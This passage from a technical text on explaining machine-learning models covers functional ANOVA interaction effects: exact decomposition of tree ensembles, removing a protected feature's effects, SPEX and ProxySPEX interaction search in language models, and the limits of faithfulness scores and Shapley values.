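| California housing | Squared error | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Abalone | Squared error | 0.432 | 0.427 |
| German credit | Ranking accuracy | 0.787 | 0.778 |
| Online news | Ranking accuracy | 0.723 | 0.720 |
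| Letter recognition | Ranking accuracy | 0.996 | 0.994 |

The table shows that a sum of small effects can predict these targets about as well as the black box. It doesn't establish Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogates approximate the black boxes closely, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree. If the errors of the two housing models were unrelated, their predictions would differ by a mean square of 0.33, a third of the variance of house prices in these units. The surrogate for abalone even has a lower error than the model it is supposed to imitate. One would need the uninterpreted variation ratio to learn whether the sum of small effects also explains the black box.

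### Exact terms for tree ensembles

Some models are already sums of small functions, and an analyst can then calculate every effect without leaving anything out. Hiabu and colleagues do this for ensembles of decision trees with marginal removal:

1. Treat each tree as a function of only the features it splits on.
2. For each subset of those features, average the tree's output over the subset.
3. Add and subtract these averages to obtain the tree's effects.
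4. Add up the effects of all the trees.

Suppose one tree uses x₁ and x₂, and another uses x₃, x₄ and x₅. Treating the model as one function of five features would require 31 averages. Treating the trees separately requires only 3 + 7 = 10, none involving more than three features.

Using bicycle rental data, Hiabu and colleagues found three-way interactions that pairwise plots would have missed. For example, the interaction between temperature and hour of the day was stronger on non-working days.

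The complete list of effects is also useful for removing a protected feature from a model. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men worked an average of 40 hours a week and women 30. Everyone earned 1 unit per weekly hour, and men received an additional 20 for being men. The median difference in predicted salary was:

| Model | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|
| Full model | 29.79 |
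| Retrained without sex | 29.79 |
| Full model without the effects that involve sex | 10.57 |

Retraining changed nothing, because working hours largely reveal a person's sex. Deleting the effects left a gap close to the 10 units explained by the difference in hours. If the list of effects stopped at pairs, deleting them would leave any larger interactions involving sex in the black box.

The calculation is feasible only if each tree uses few features, since a tree that uses 20 features would need about a million averages. Hiabu and colleagues consider the full decomposition infeasible for a model with many inputs unless the model is a sum of functions that each use only a few of them.

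Some models have a structure that can make exact calculation possible even when all the interactions are present. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2026) study a class of statistical models in which each interaction is built by multiplying the same single-feature functions. They can therefore use a short recursion to sum over all 2ᵈ sets in time that grows only with the square of d. But they point out that nobody could read so many terms, and they report one Shapley value per feature instead.

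### Interactions in long texts

Language models are the hardest case, because one input can have hundreds of words. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, after cutting every sentence to 50 tokens, which leaves at most 1,225 pairs per sentence. In BERT, tokens from the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more strongly than the average pair.

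Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle up to about 1,000 inputs and do not limit the search to pairs. They hide random selections of words and write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. A set's term changes sign whenever one of its words is hidden or restored. This is functional ANOVA with the hiding of each word as an independent yes/no feature, so the variances of the terms add up. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few terms are large and search for them in three steps:

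1. Choose the selections of hidden words according to an error-correcting code, a scheme that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, and run the model on each.
2. Split the results into many small sums of terms. If a sum contains only one large term, the pattern of its sign changes identifies the words involved.
3. Subtract the terms found so far, which leaves other large terms on their own, and repeat until no new ones appear.

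In tests on film reviews and two question-answering tasks, the resulting surrogates reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For one question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

The method is expensive, at about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that strong interactions in language models usually come with strong smaller ones. On samples from two tasks, they took each strong interaction and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest terms. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the algorithm uses them as an intermediate step:

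1. Hide random selections of words and run the language model on each version.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the outputs from the selections.
3. Calculate the trees' terms exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.
4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate the sizes of these terms from the original outputs.

Butler and colleagues tested inputs of these lengths. The last column follows from their largest budget, 8n log₂ n runs for n inputs:

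| Task | Model | Number of inputs | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 16,000–37,000 |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 256–512 words | 16,000–37,000 |
| Answering questions from several articles | Llama-3.1-8B | 64–128 sentences | 3,000–7,000 |
| Matching images and captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | 2,800–4,400 |

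The surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. The additive surrogates stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that interactions caused the remaining error.

In another experiment, Butler and colleagues explained the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on history questions in terms of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They divided the variance into the heads' separate effects, interactions within a layer and interactions between layers. A partition into groups calls for this kind of report, and here the groups are the layers. The interactions, particularly those within a layer, accounted for much more of the variance in the deeper layers.

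### When interactions are dense or large

Kang and colleagues warn that their search can fail if there are many important interactions instead of a few. ProxySPEX is also weak when interactions among many features don't come with effects from smaller groups of those features. If the output depends only on whether an odd number of three words is present, no single word or pair has any effect, so the trees have no useful first split. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did badly on such functions.

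A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out a large omission either, because it measures how well the surrogate predicts the outputs for random selections of words. Suppose that each of a text's ten words adds 1 to the output and that all ten together add another 10, so the output for the full text is 20. A random selection that keeps each word with probability ½ contains all ten only once in 1,024 times. The best additive surrogate therefore explains 96% of the variance, but it predicts about 10 for the full text instead of 20.

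The Shapley values have the opposite problem. Each word gets 2, which adds up to exactly 20, but these scores predict the outputs for the shortened texts far worse than a constant does. An explanation of a single output should therefore report both the share of variance that the surrogate omits and the surrogate's error on the input that the reader cares about.

Some simple functions have no short description as a sum of effects. If ten independent features have mean 0 and variance 1, the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₁₀) has 1,023 effects of equal variance. Only 55 of these are main effects or pairwise interactions, and together they account for about 5% of the variance. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) argues that black-box models can be accurate because they aren't restricted to sums of low-dimensional functions, which also makes them hard to explain faithfully as such sums.

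A model can be explainable even when the reported effects leave out a large share of its variation. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case according to the most similar cases in the training data. A short list of effects would describe such a classifier poorly, but one can explain its decision by showing the training cases it used.
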